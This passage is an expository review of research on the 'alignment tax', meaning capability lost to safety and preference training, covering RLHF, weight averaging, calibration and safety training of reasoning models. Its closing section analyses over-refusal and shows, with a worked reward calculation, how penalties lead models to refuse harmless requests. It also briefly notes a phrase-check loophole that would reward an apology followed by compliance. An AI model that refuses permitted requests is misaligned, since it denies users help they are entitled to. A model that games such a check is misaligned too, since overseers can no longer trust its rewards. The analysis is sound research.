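Young extends the theory to two safety objectives, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the example. Suppose that the cosine between their directions is −0.2, so they conflict slightly, and that a reasoning capability has a cosine of 0.5 with helpfulness and −0.5 with harmlessness. If training must leave reasoning unchanged, only the parts of the two directions at right angles to it still matter. The cosine between those parts is:

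(−0.2 − 0.5 × (−0.5)) / √((1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.25)) ≈ 0.07

The conflict has apparently disappeared, and the paper concludes that preserving such a capability strictly improves the trade-off between the two aims. It suggests looking for more such capabilities and holding them fixed.

But requiring that reasoning stay unchanged can't make a better result possible, because every shift that meets the requirement was already available without it. The result only looks better because the paper measures each gain as a share of the most that is still achievable, and the requirement lowers that maximum. In absolute terms, with B = 1, the largest equal gain in helpfulness and harmlessness in this example is 0.632 with or without the requirement. Holding a capability fixed might still help a training algorithm that would otherwise fail to find the best shift, but we can't tell from the geometry whether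 it would.

### Will larger models pay less?

The theory also predicts how the tax rate changes with size. Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so even unrelated features can't all be at right angles. Some of the overlap between safety and capability should therefore be accidental, and a wider model, with more dimensions, has room to reduce it. Other overlap comes from the tasks themselves. Young gives the example of persuasive writing, which may depend on the same skills as manipulation, such as predicting what the reader believes. This part should remain however large the model becomes:

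tax rate = part due to related capabilities + part due to crowding

If features are packed at random, the crowding part is roughly the number of unrelated capabilities divided by the number of dimensions. With 100 such capabilities, it is about 0.024 in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 0.012 in one with 8,192. If one related capability has a cosine of 0.3 with safety, it contributes 0.09 in both models. The total falls from about 0.114 to 0.102 and can't fall below 0.09. If the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, the crowding part doesn't shrink.

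Squaring the cosine removes its sign here too. A cosine of −0.3 contributes 0.09, the same as 0.3, so what Young calls the irreducible tax could be a permanent loss or a permanent gain.

The paper proposes measuring each task's tax rate across a family of models of different sizes. A rate that falls with size would suggest crowding, and one that levels off would suggest a real link between the task and safety. Researchers could also measure the angles before alignment training and check whether they predict which capabilities suffer. The paper contains no experiments, and no later test appears to have been published by October 2026. It shows that the theory is consistent with several earlier findings, such as larger losses in reasoning than in other abilities, but Young doesn't count this as evidence because any model with an adjustable degree of overlap would fit them.

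The theory also rests on strong assumptions. The formula holds for small shifts at a single layer, and the directions may rotate as training continues. It counts a unit of movement the same in every direction unless someone first rescales the space. It describes the average effect over many prompts, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the worst one. Safety may be no easier to reduce to one direction than sycophancy was for Fein and colleagues, and the theory gives no way to check whether the chosen direction represents what people mean by safety.

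### When capability training costs safety

Conversely, capability training can make a model less safe, for example when a company fine-tunes a safe chatbot on its own programming data. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, study this loss of safety and two ways to limit it.

One way is to mix safety examples into the fine-tuning:

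loss = task loss + λ × loss on safety examples

The original safety data are often secret, so engineers may have to use a substitute. Chen and colleagues prove that the safety loss is smaller when λ is larger and when the substitute resembles the original. They also prove that the loss in the new capability is at most λ times a sum over the prompts that appear in both the safety data and the task data. Each of these prompts adds its share of the safety data multiplied by the KL divergence between the safe answers and the task's answers. If 10% of the safety prompts also appear in the task data, the divergence on each is 2 and λ is 0.5, the capability loss is at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1.

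If no prompt appears in both datasets, this limit is zero, so the model can learn the new task perfectly and keep the safety examples too. This result is odd for a paper about a "fundamental" trade-off, and it follows from assuming that the model can learn the right answers to any prompt without changing its answers to others. Real networks use the same weights for everything, and in Young's theory this sharing causes the conflict. The paper's theorems also give only upper limits on the losses, so they don't show that any loss has to occur.

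The other way is to keep the weights close to those of the safe model. The loss on the safety data can then rise by at most the distance the weights are allowed to move, multiplied by the steepest rate at which that loss can change nearby. This method needs no safety data, but it leaves the model less room to learn.

The experiments fit the theory, but they involved no harmful requests and so don't measure safety in the ordinary sense. The team first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Orca, a set of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, and treated this as the "safety" training. They then fine-tuned the model on other instructions, code or reasoning problems, and measured how much worse it fitted Orca. Code, which has little in common with Orca's prompts, gave the smallest capability loss, and keeping the weights close to the starting model limited learning more than mixing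 in examples did. The results show how a model forgets one set of instructions while learning another, and safe behaviour could fade at a different rate.

*The Geometry of Forgetting*, a 2026 conference paper, uses "alignment tax" in yet another sense: the performance on a new task that engineers give up to keep a model aligned while fine-tuning it. This loss is measured against a model fine-tuned without that restriction. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports it alongside rates of harmful answers. SafeLoRA, a method that restricts fine-tuning to preserve safety, made two Llama models safer on all four datasets tested but consistently lowered their accuracy. The pattern didn't hold for Qwen models. After fine-tuning on a science dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was both less safe and less accurate with SafeLoRA than with ordinary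 fine-tuning.

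## What did preference training cost chat assistants?

The best-known measurements of the alignment tax come from early chat assistants trained with RLHF. Most measurements compared an assistant with an earlier version of the same model, so the results combine the effects of safety data and preference training in general.

### InstructGPT lost skills without safety training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with PPO on human comparisons. People clearly preferred its answers to GPT-3's, but it scored lower on standard tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. InstructGPT apparently had no harmlessness training, so preference training can cause an alignment tax without any safety objective.

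OpenAI's remedy was to have the model keep practising its original task during reinforcement learning. The new objective, called PPO-ptx, adds a third term to the usual two:

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference) + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

The third term rewards the model for predicting ordinary text, as in pretraining. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that γ controls the strength of this term and that setting γ to zero gives plain PPO. The KL penalty offers less protection because it compares the two models only on responses to the training prompts. If few of those prompts involve translation, the model can get worse at translating with little penalty.

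Mixing in pretraining text reduced the drops in performance on all these tests, and the model did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It still did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation.

### A loss for small models and a gain for large ones

Bai and colleagues did include harmlessness, training models of many sizes on both halves of HH-RLHF. They compared these models with the raw pretrained ones on seven tests of knowledge, language and common sense. The smaller models scored lower after the training, a drop the paper describes as a "severe" alignment tax. When the prompt contained only the question, the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters beat their pretrained versions on every test except TriviaQA. When it also contained solved examples, they did about as well as before.

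RLHF raised the large models' scores only when they were not shown solved examples. It therefore probably taught them to recognise what a question asks for, which the examples would have shown them anyway, rather than new facts or skills. Bai and colleagues give a similar explanation for why RLHF on ordinary conversation made models fine-tuned on code better at programming. Much of this "alignment bonus" is therefore probably better instruction following, which appears as a gain in capability when the model is compared with a pretrained one.

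Bai and colleagues explain why size mattered by citing earlier evidence that larger models forget less when they learn something new. They also warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about alignment. The warning applies to much of the later research, which often uses models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

The experiment shows that a large model can learn from harmlessness data and still outperform its pretrained version. It doesn't show that the harmlessness data didn't reduce the gains, since the same model might have improved more with helpfulness data alone.

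### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI later ran the multiple-choice parts of its exam collection on GPT-4 before and after RLHF. The average was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) concludes that post-training doesn't substantially alter the base model's capability. Scores on individual exams changed much more:

| Exam | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
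| US chemistry olympiad (local exam) | 51.7% | 63.3% | +11.6 |
| GRE quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% | +10.0 |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% | +5.0 |
| SAT maths | 91.4% | 86.2% | −5.2 |
| AP art history | 72.5% | 66.2% | −6.3 |
| SAT writing | 90.9% | 84.1% | −6.8 |

Chance could explain many of these changes. The chemistry exam has 60 questions, so the largest gain in the table is only seven more correct answers. But an average can also hide real losses in some subjects behind gains in others. OpenAI left free-response questions out of the comparison because the way it collected answers probably favoured the model that was better at following instructions.

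OpenAI says it has used rule-based safety rewards since GPT-4's launch, so the training probably included substantial safety work. The near-equal averages suggest that the training as a whole did little harm to multiple-choice exam scores, but they can't isolate the effect of the safety work.

The report did find that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and much less so afterwards. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

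### Plotting reward against lost skills

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracked how the tax builds up during training, which a comparison of models before and after training can't show. The researchers instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and used that version as their reference model before any preference training. Gains from instruction tuning therefore couldn't hide a loss from preference training, as they may have in Anthropic's experiment.

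The team then trained the model on HH-RLHF by rejection sampling. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each, and the team fine-tuned the model on those answers. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse. Scores on commonsense questions rose at first and then fell.

Lin and colleagues tested several remedies, each at different strengths, and plotted the reward against the scores on these tasks. They tried stopping early, penalising changes to the weights or to the model's predictions, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. These methods reduced the tax but also lowered the reward. The best trade-offs came from a very simple method, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF:

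averaged weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after

A weight that was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.60 after it becomes 0.54 when α is 0.4. As with P-SACPO, engineers can try different mixtures without retraining.

Averaging gave a better Pareto front than nearly all the other methods, and in a separate test with PPO it was much more effective than a larger KL penalty. Mixing in pretraining text, as InstructGPT did, worked better than averaging for reading comprehension but worse for common sense and translation, even when the team used four times as much pretraining text as preference data. By the paper's token counts, that was only about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens (the paper's prose gives even smaller percentages). The sample may have contained too few examples of some skills to preserve them.

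Lin and colleagues recommend an α of 0.2, which they say reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. By their formula, this keeps only a fifth of the change RLHF made to the weights. It would be surprising if such a small share kept the full reward, so anyone using the method should test other values too.

### Why averaging might work

The paper explains the result with a simplified model in which each network relies on n features of its input, any of which can mislead it. Averaging two networks pools their features, and a varied set is less likely to fail all at once. For two similar tasks, accuracy depends on a quantity that averaging multiplies by:

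√(2n / (n + number of shared features))

This factor is about 1.41 if the networks share no features, 1.15 if they share half, and 1 if they share all of them, in which case averaging brings no gain. Averaging also doesn't help if the tasks have nothing in common, because one network's features don't help with the other's task.

The theory suggests that averaging should work best in a network's early layers, which handle basic features, such as word meanings, that matter for both translation and conversation. To test this, the team divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the task scores, and it did the same in models trained with PPO and DPO. This matches the theory's prediction about early layers, although the theory describes simple classifiers and can't predict how large the gain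 should be in a language model.

Lin and colleagues then gave each group of layers its own α and tested this on Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO. The reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and the win rate in a comparison with GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. The gains were small, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the alignment tax remains.

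None of these tests shows whether the averaged models still refused harmful requests. In the OpenLLaMA experiments, a single reward covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the reward could stay steady even if the model became less safe.

### Overconfidence and a cost of merging

Many open models lose calibration in post-training, as GPT-4 did. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) measured this in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* using expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and gets half of them right, the gap for that group is 0.4.

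On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the pretrained versions of seven models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families had calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.07, while the post-trained versions had errors of 0.33 to 0.66. Accuracy changed by no more than 3 percentage points. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from about 40% to more than 90% after post-training, without a matching gain in accuracy.

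The accuracy results also limit how far Anthropic's finding about size generalizes. In the Gemma family, the two smaller models improved on MMLU-Pro after post-training, while the 12-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models got worse. But the training recipes differed from Anthropic's, and post-training here covers every step that turns the pretrained model into an assistant, so the comparison can't show whether safety data, preference training or instruction tuning caused the overconfidence.

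Like Lin and colleagues, Hu and colleagues combined the weights from before and after training, which they call merging, but they started from the pretrained model instead of an instruction-tuned one. The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B, where a share of 0 is the pretrained model and 1 is the post-trained one. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the paper uses ToxiGen as a safety test for toxic language. Higher scores are better in every column except calibration error.

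| Share of post-trained model | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error | IFEval | Hard maths | ToxiGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 38.8% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

At a share of 0.4, the merged model was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either of its parent models, and its calibration error was less than half that of the post-trained model. Hu and colleagues call such points "sweet spots". But this merged model lost much of the post-trained model's ability to follow instructions and solve hard maths problems, along with almost all of its gain on ToxiGen.

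The safety gain also shrank first. At a share of 0.9, the model kept nearly all its gains in instruction following and maths but lost about two-thirds of its gain on ToxiGen. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, every merge scored slightly below the pretrained model on ToxiGen, although the paper says that no merged model is less safe than the base model. Gemma's pretrained version and its first five merges all scored 43.2 or 43.3, which looks like a floor, so the test may miss gradual changes. It also doesn't measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Still, the results show why engineers who use merging to reduce the tax should test safety separately.

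If the only problem is overconfidence, temperature scaling is a gentler remedy. It rescales the model's confidence without changing the weights or which answer ranks first. Hu and colleagues point out that it can't improve accuracy and requires labelled examples for each task.

### Comparing four training methods

The studies so far used different models and data, so it is hard to tell whether the choice of algorithm matters. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model with four methods: PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from individual answers marked as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary supervised training and has no reference model.

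All four runs started from the same instruction-tuned model and used about 9,700 general examples and 10,800 safety examples. The safety examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the answers. The factuality score in the table is the share of answers the judge rated at least as good as a reference answer. The safety score combines two measures of harmful answers with one of needless refusals. "Familiar" prompts resemble the training data, while "new" ones come from other datasets.

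| Training | Factuality, familiar | Factuality, new | Safety, familiar | Safety, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction tuning only | 74.0% | 60.5% | 86.0% | 60.2% |
| PPO | 77.6% | 58.9% | 95.9% | 86.2% |
| DPO | 76.5% | 66.2% | 96.6% | 91.7% |
| KTO | 79.7% | 66.9% | 98.0% | 80.3% |
| ORPO | 77.6% | 62.1% | 93.4% | 71.2% |

All four methods made the model safer without a clear loss of factuality. The only drop was 1.6 points for PPO on new prompts, and it is doubtful because the paper gives conflicting figures. At a low sampling temperature, one table lists PPO's factuality on these prompts as 58.9%, while another implies 65.7%.

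The methods differed more in how well safety carried over to new prompts. KTO scored highest for safety on familiar prompts, but its score fell by about 18 points on new ones, while DPO's fell by only 5. This ranking may not hold for other models. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2, without PPO, the DPO model gave harmful answers to about 42% of the prompts in one of the new safety datasets, compared with 16% for KTO.

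Preference training can also make a model's answers more alike. Janiak and colleagues had each model answer the same prompt 16 times and measured variety in three ways. The combined score barely changed, but variety in meaning fell after every method except ORPO. DPO and KTO also tended to make answers longer. PPO didn't, although an earlier PPO model, trained on similar instruction data without the safety examples, had strongly tended to give longer answers. The safety data may have weakened the preference for length, but the two models came from different projects.

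Janiak and colleagues' design doesn't fully isolate the effect of adding safety preference data, although they say it does. The starting model had received neither safety data nor preference training, and each run added both. Separating the two effects would require also training models on the general preferences alone, using the same four methods. OpenAI did include a policy trained only for helpfulness in its tests of Rule-Based Rewards, and found no loss of capability beyond the noise.

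## Do reasoning models lose more from safety training?

Early chat assistants mostly answered straight away. A reasoning model first writes out a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of words, and its results in hard maths and science depend on that reasoning. If safety training disrupts the reasoning, a reasoning model could lose more capability than an ordinary chatbot would.

Reasoning models may lose more from safety training because errors compound over many steps. If a model never corrects its mistakes and gets each step right 99% of the time, it will solve a 50-step problem about 61% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to about 36%. Safety data can also teach a model to cut its thinking short, because the ideal response to a dangerous request is often a quick refusal, and the habit may spread to problems that need long working. The order of training may matter too, since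 developers often add safety after reasoning, and the safety data may contain no maths to maintain the earlier skill.

### A thousand refusals

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had built from one of Alibaba's Qwen chat models. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses word by word, without any reward.

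They compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every chain of thought is the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. SafeChain has long, varied reasoning about each request, written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. The table gives accuracy on a US maths competition (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a set of maths problems (MATH500), along with the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

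| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model worse at these tests than before it had learned to reason. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points. The form of the data clearly mattered, though part of the difference in accuracy may result from DirectRefusal's larger safety gain. DirectRefusal's training questions also came from the same collection as the safety test questions, which may have inflated its safety score.

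Two more 32-billion-parameter models each lost about 15 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal. SafeChain's effects varied more. The model DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs lost only 1 point, and Huang and colleagues suspect that data from a related model do less damage. The other model, LIMO, lost 8 points and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The researchers measured the loss against the reasoning model just before safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses the same baseline in its formal definition of the tax. The researchers didn't train a control model on 1,000 examples unrelated to safety, or report how many of the maths and science questions the new models refused. They also didn't give the original Qwen chat model the same safety training. The experiment therefore shows that a reasoning model can lose a great deal, but not that it loses more than a chat model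 would.

Short refusals can't be the whole explanation either. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 on three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each. Its average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5% with DirectRefusal and to 40.7% with STAR-1, whose responses reason about a written safety policy. With R1-ACT it fell to 21.1%, almost as far as with DirectRefusal, even though R1-ACT's responses also contain reasoning. That reasoning, however, follows a fixed three-part pattern of interpreting the request, assessing whether it is harmful and then deciding what to do.

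### Replacing imitation with a reward

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make R1 more helpful and harmless, and Huang and colleagues say their results might not apply to that method. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared the two approaches directly. They took the prompts from STAR-1 and had each model write its own responses. A general-purpose reward model scored the reasoning and the answer together, and a PPO-like algorithm without a critic updated the policy.

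The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Safety is the refusal rate on AIR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that break regulations or company policies. Reasoning is the average of the paper's scores on GPQA, MATH500 and two years of AIME.

| Training | DeepSeek safety | DeepSeek reasoning | Qwen3 safety | Qwen3 reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
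| None | 0.26 | 54.5% | 0.40 | 67.7% |
| Imitation, R2D-R1 data | 0.41 | 50.6% | 0.43 | 59.9% |
| Imitation, SafeChain data | 0.25 | 52.7% | 0.29 | 64.7% |
| Imitation, STAR-1 data | 0.59 | 54.5% | 0.51 | 68.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 0.66 | 55.9% | 0.58 | 68.5% |

Reinforcement learning gave the best safety and the best average reasoning for both models. But imitation of STAR-1 didn't lower average reasoning either, so most of the damage in the table comes from two poor datasets rather than from imitation itself. The gap in reasoning between the two STAR-1 rows is 1.4 points for DeepSeek and 0.4 for Qwen3, which could be noise because each year's AIME has only 30 problems. These results contradict *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which defines the safety tax as a loss that fine-tuning on safety data "inevitably"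 causes.

Xie and colleagues' model lost 17 points after training on STAR-1, while these two lost none. The models, test settings and learning rates all differ. Xie and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, as Huang and colleagues did, while Jia and colleagues used a tenth of that for imitation. Some of the largest losses may therefore come from training too aggressively.

A third model, IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny, has a different architecture. Imitating STAR-1's responses raised its safety score by only 0.02 on another benchmark, AttaQ, compared with 0.39 for the DeepSeek model. Jia and colleagues say this is because DeepSeek-R1 wrote those responses. Reinforcement learning made Granite safer in most categories of harm, but the paper gives no reasoning results for Granite.

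To explain the advantage of reinforcement learning, Jia and colleagues measure the entropy of the model's predictions at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a chain of thought often changes direction. Entropy is high when several continuations are likely. On AIME problems, it averaged 3.12 for the original DeepSeek model, 3.00 after reinforcement learning and 2.73 after imitation. They conclude that imitation makes the model explore too few solutions. But the model trained by imitation scored 46.9% on the same problems, slightly above the original's 46.3%, so the lower entropy did no visible harm there.

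The safety results are limited too, because AIR-Bench rewards refusals and the paper doesn't report how often the models refused harmless requests. The paper also leaves out targeted attacks. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that models trained with existing methods, including reinforcement learning, still give unsafe responses to difficult prompts.

### A reward for refusing correctly

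*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) uses PPO with a much simpler safety reward. The only safety label it needs is whether each prompt is harmful. The model must write safety reasoning and then an answer, and a program checks whether the response follows this format and whether the answer contains a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Following the format always earns points. A refusal earns additional points if the prompt is harmful and loses the same number if it is harmless.

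This reward alone would rate all non-refusing answers to a harmless question equally, so a second reward measures helpfulness. The model answers each harmless prompt several times, and a reward model scores the answers. The method normalises the scores within the group, as GRPO does, then sets negative values to zero. The table uses invented numbers. The format and the refusal are each worth 1 point, and the reward model has given four answers to one harmless question scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, with the 0 going to the refusal.

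| Response | Format | Refusal | Helpfulness | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request, refusal | 1 | +1 | none | 2 |
| Harmful request, willing answer | 1 | 0 | none | 1 |
| Harmless request, best answer | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Harmless request, average answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless request, refusal | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Changing negative values to zero keeps weak but willing answers from scoring below a refusal. Without this step, a willing answer with a normalised score of −1.4 would total −0.4, and the model would score higher by refusing. The phrase check is the weak point because it would give the refusal reward to a response that apologises and then complies. The evaluation applies the same check before a safety classifier, so it might miss some of these responses.

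The method needed fewer than 200 training steps. Under PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewriting a harmful request until it works, the attack success rate fell from 67.7% to 4.6% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 44.4% to 0.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose by 4.4 and 2.9 points for the two Qwen models but fell by 8.3 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On the usual test set of 1,319 problems, that fall is about 110 fewer correct answers, too many to dismiss as chance. All three models also lost between 0.1 and 2.1 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The paper's claim to break the trade-off between safety and usefulness is therefore too strong. Zhang and colleagues also trained models by imitation, but they report only the safety of those models, so the experiment can't show which approach reduces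 capability more. The models tested are also ordinary chat models, without the long chains of thought that DirectRefusal damaged.

### Adding a safety check after the reasoning

Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, leave the chain of thought in place and add a safety check between it and the answer. They had noticed that models often recognise a danger when they look back at their own reasoning. When they showed an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model prompts it had answered harmfully, together with what it had written, it identified the risk in 45% to 88% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

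The model is first trained to imitate 30,000 of its own responses, split equally between ordinary requests, harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training). Only the responses to harmful requests and jailbreaks include a safety check. The model is then trained with DPO on pairs of its own responses to more jailbreaks. Safe responses rank above unsafe ones, and responses with the check rank above those without it.

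Across four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 16.2% to 3.6% for direct requests and from 27.2% to 7.8% for jailbreaks. The average general score barely changed, from 0.765 to 0.764. But the general tests cover school science, reading comprehension and common sense, with no hard maths, so we can't tell from them whether training damaged long chains of thought. They can detect some damage, though, as imitating STAR-1 lowered scores on WinoGrande, the common-sense test, by about 13 points in both 8-billion-parameter models.

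The safety check may not be the only reason the model avoided that loss. Miao and colleagues also used the model's own responses and mixed in 10,000 ordinary examples, and they didn't test these changes one at a time.

### Algorithm, data or helpfulness reward?

Imitation and reinforcement learning treat unfamiliar text differently. Imitation minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each target word. A word with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to this loss, while one with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9, so training pulls hardest towards words the model would rarely have chosen. Reinforcement learning only reweights responses that the model already produces, which is gentler but requires some of those responses to be safe. *ThinkSafe* (2026) notes a similar problem with training a model on its own outputs, since a strong tendency to be helpful can suppress safe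 outputs.

Jia and colleagues kept the prompts the same but changed the algorithm, the source of the responses and the training signal together, so we can't tell from their result which change mattered. Their reward model also scores general quality, which may have protected helpfulness as well.

Xie and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of where the responses came from. They still trained the model by imitation on the same prompts, but first had it rewrite each reasoning trace and answer in its own words.

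| Dataset | Reasoning, original responses | Reasoning, rewritten responses | Safety, original | Safety, rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewriting the data recovered much of the lost accuracy with little loss of safety. The algorithm didn't change, so it can't explain the gain. Xie and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between the data and the model's usual style is a main cause of the accuracy loss. But rewriting also replaces stock phrases with varied text, and the gain was large only for the two datasets built on a fixed pattern. Having a different model do the rewriting would show whether the gain comes from the original model's own words or from variety.

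Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested whether fresh responses matter. In their method, the model keeps writing new responses during training, and a frozen copy of it, given extra safety instructions, guides every word. With matched data, this gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than learning from a fixed set of the model's own responses or from an outside teacher. The gains were largest for the smallest models, at 8.9 points for one with 1.5 billion parameters. Most of the change was in the early words, which determine whether the model complies. *EOPSA* (2026) likewise found about 80% of the training signal in about 8% of the tokens, and attributes the distortion of general abilities to style changes in the rest.

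However, a model can lose some of its skills even when it trains on its own outputs, as OpenLLaMA did in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang and colleagues tested the helpfulness reward by removing it while keeping the algorithm and the safety reward. General performance suffered without it, and including it had not weakened safety. So, at least in small chat models, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs was not enough by itself to protect capability.

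None of these experiments isolates the effect of the algorithm. To do that, researchers could have a model answer one set of prompts, score the answers with one reward model, and compare imitation of the best answers with reinforcement learning on all of them. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) offers a hint from the reverse case, in which developers teach reasoning to a model that is already safe. It found that imitation disturbed existing safety behaviour more than reinforcement learning did, though the data may have differed here too.

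### Evidence from larger models

The direct comparison by Jia and colleagues stops at 8 billion parameters, and they warn that larger models may behave differently. Imitation has been tested on larger models. Xie and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal experiment on s1.1-32B, with the same learning rate and number of passes. Accuracy on GPQA fell to about 35% in both experiments, but accuracy on MATH500 fell to 74.4% in the repeat, compared with 48.8% in the earlier experiment. Both experiments found a loss at this size, but a single run can't reliably show how large it is. Rewriting the data raised the average reasoning score from 47.0% to 60.1%, still below the original model's 68.4%.

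In Miao and colleagues' tests, imitating STAR-1 lowered the WinoGrande score of a 70-billion-parameter model by only 0.3 points, compared with 13 for the 8-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek family. But it also improved safety less in the larger model. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, harmful answers fell from 26% to 19% in the larger model and from 35% to 14% in the smaller one. The safety check brought the larger model's rate down to 0.6%, and its scores on all three general tests rose very slightly.

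Large reasoning models can evidently be safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, and the three safest, with 20, 80 and 120 billion parameters, were all reasoning models. But a ranking of finished models can't show how much capability they lost in safety training.

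## Does a safety reward make models refuse harmless requests?

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless tasks that it is still able to do. Users notice these refusals quickly, but maths and science tests can fail to detect them because few of the questions sound dangerous. In OpenAI's tests of Rule-Based Rewards, for example, training on human safety comparisons made needless refusals much more common without measurably lowering scores on capability tests.

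### Why refusing can be the better bet

A reward that penalises harm can encourage over-refusal even if nobody intends it. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Most people who ask want to avoid an accident, but a few might want to make a toxic gas. A careful answer earns 1 point if the reward model judges it safe and loses 4 points if the reward model judges it harmful. A polite refusal always earns 0.2. If p is the chance of the penalty, then:

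expected reward for answering = (1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p

The table also shows what happens if the penalty is 9 points.

| Chance of penalty | Answering, penalty of 4 | Answering, penalty of 9 | Refusing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 15% | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

With the smaller penalty, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing as long as the chance of a penalty is below 16%. With the larger penalty, the limit is 8%, so training favours refusing even when nine in ten answers would have avoided the penalty.

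The chance of a penalty depends partly on the reward model's mistakes. A scorer that reacts to alarming words, as the harmless-only scorers apparently did on XSTest, will penalise many harmless answers, and the policy will learn to refuse requests that merely resemble dangerous ones.

One remedy is to penalise needless refusals too. If the refusal in this example lost 1 point, answering would earn a higher reward on average as long as the chance of a penalty was below 40%. But someone has to decide which requests are harmless, which is hard when a request is ambiguous.

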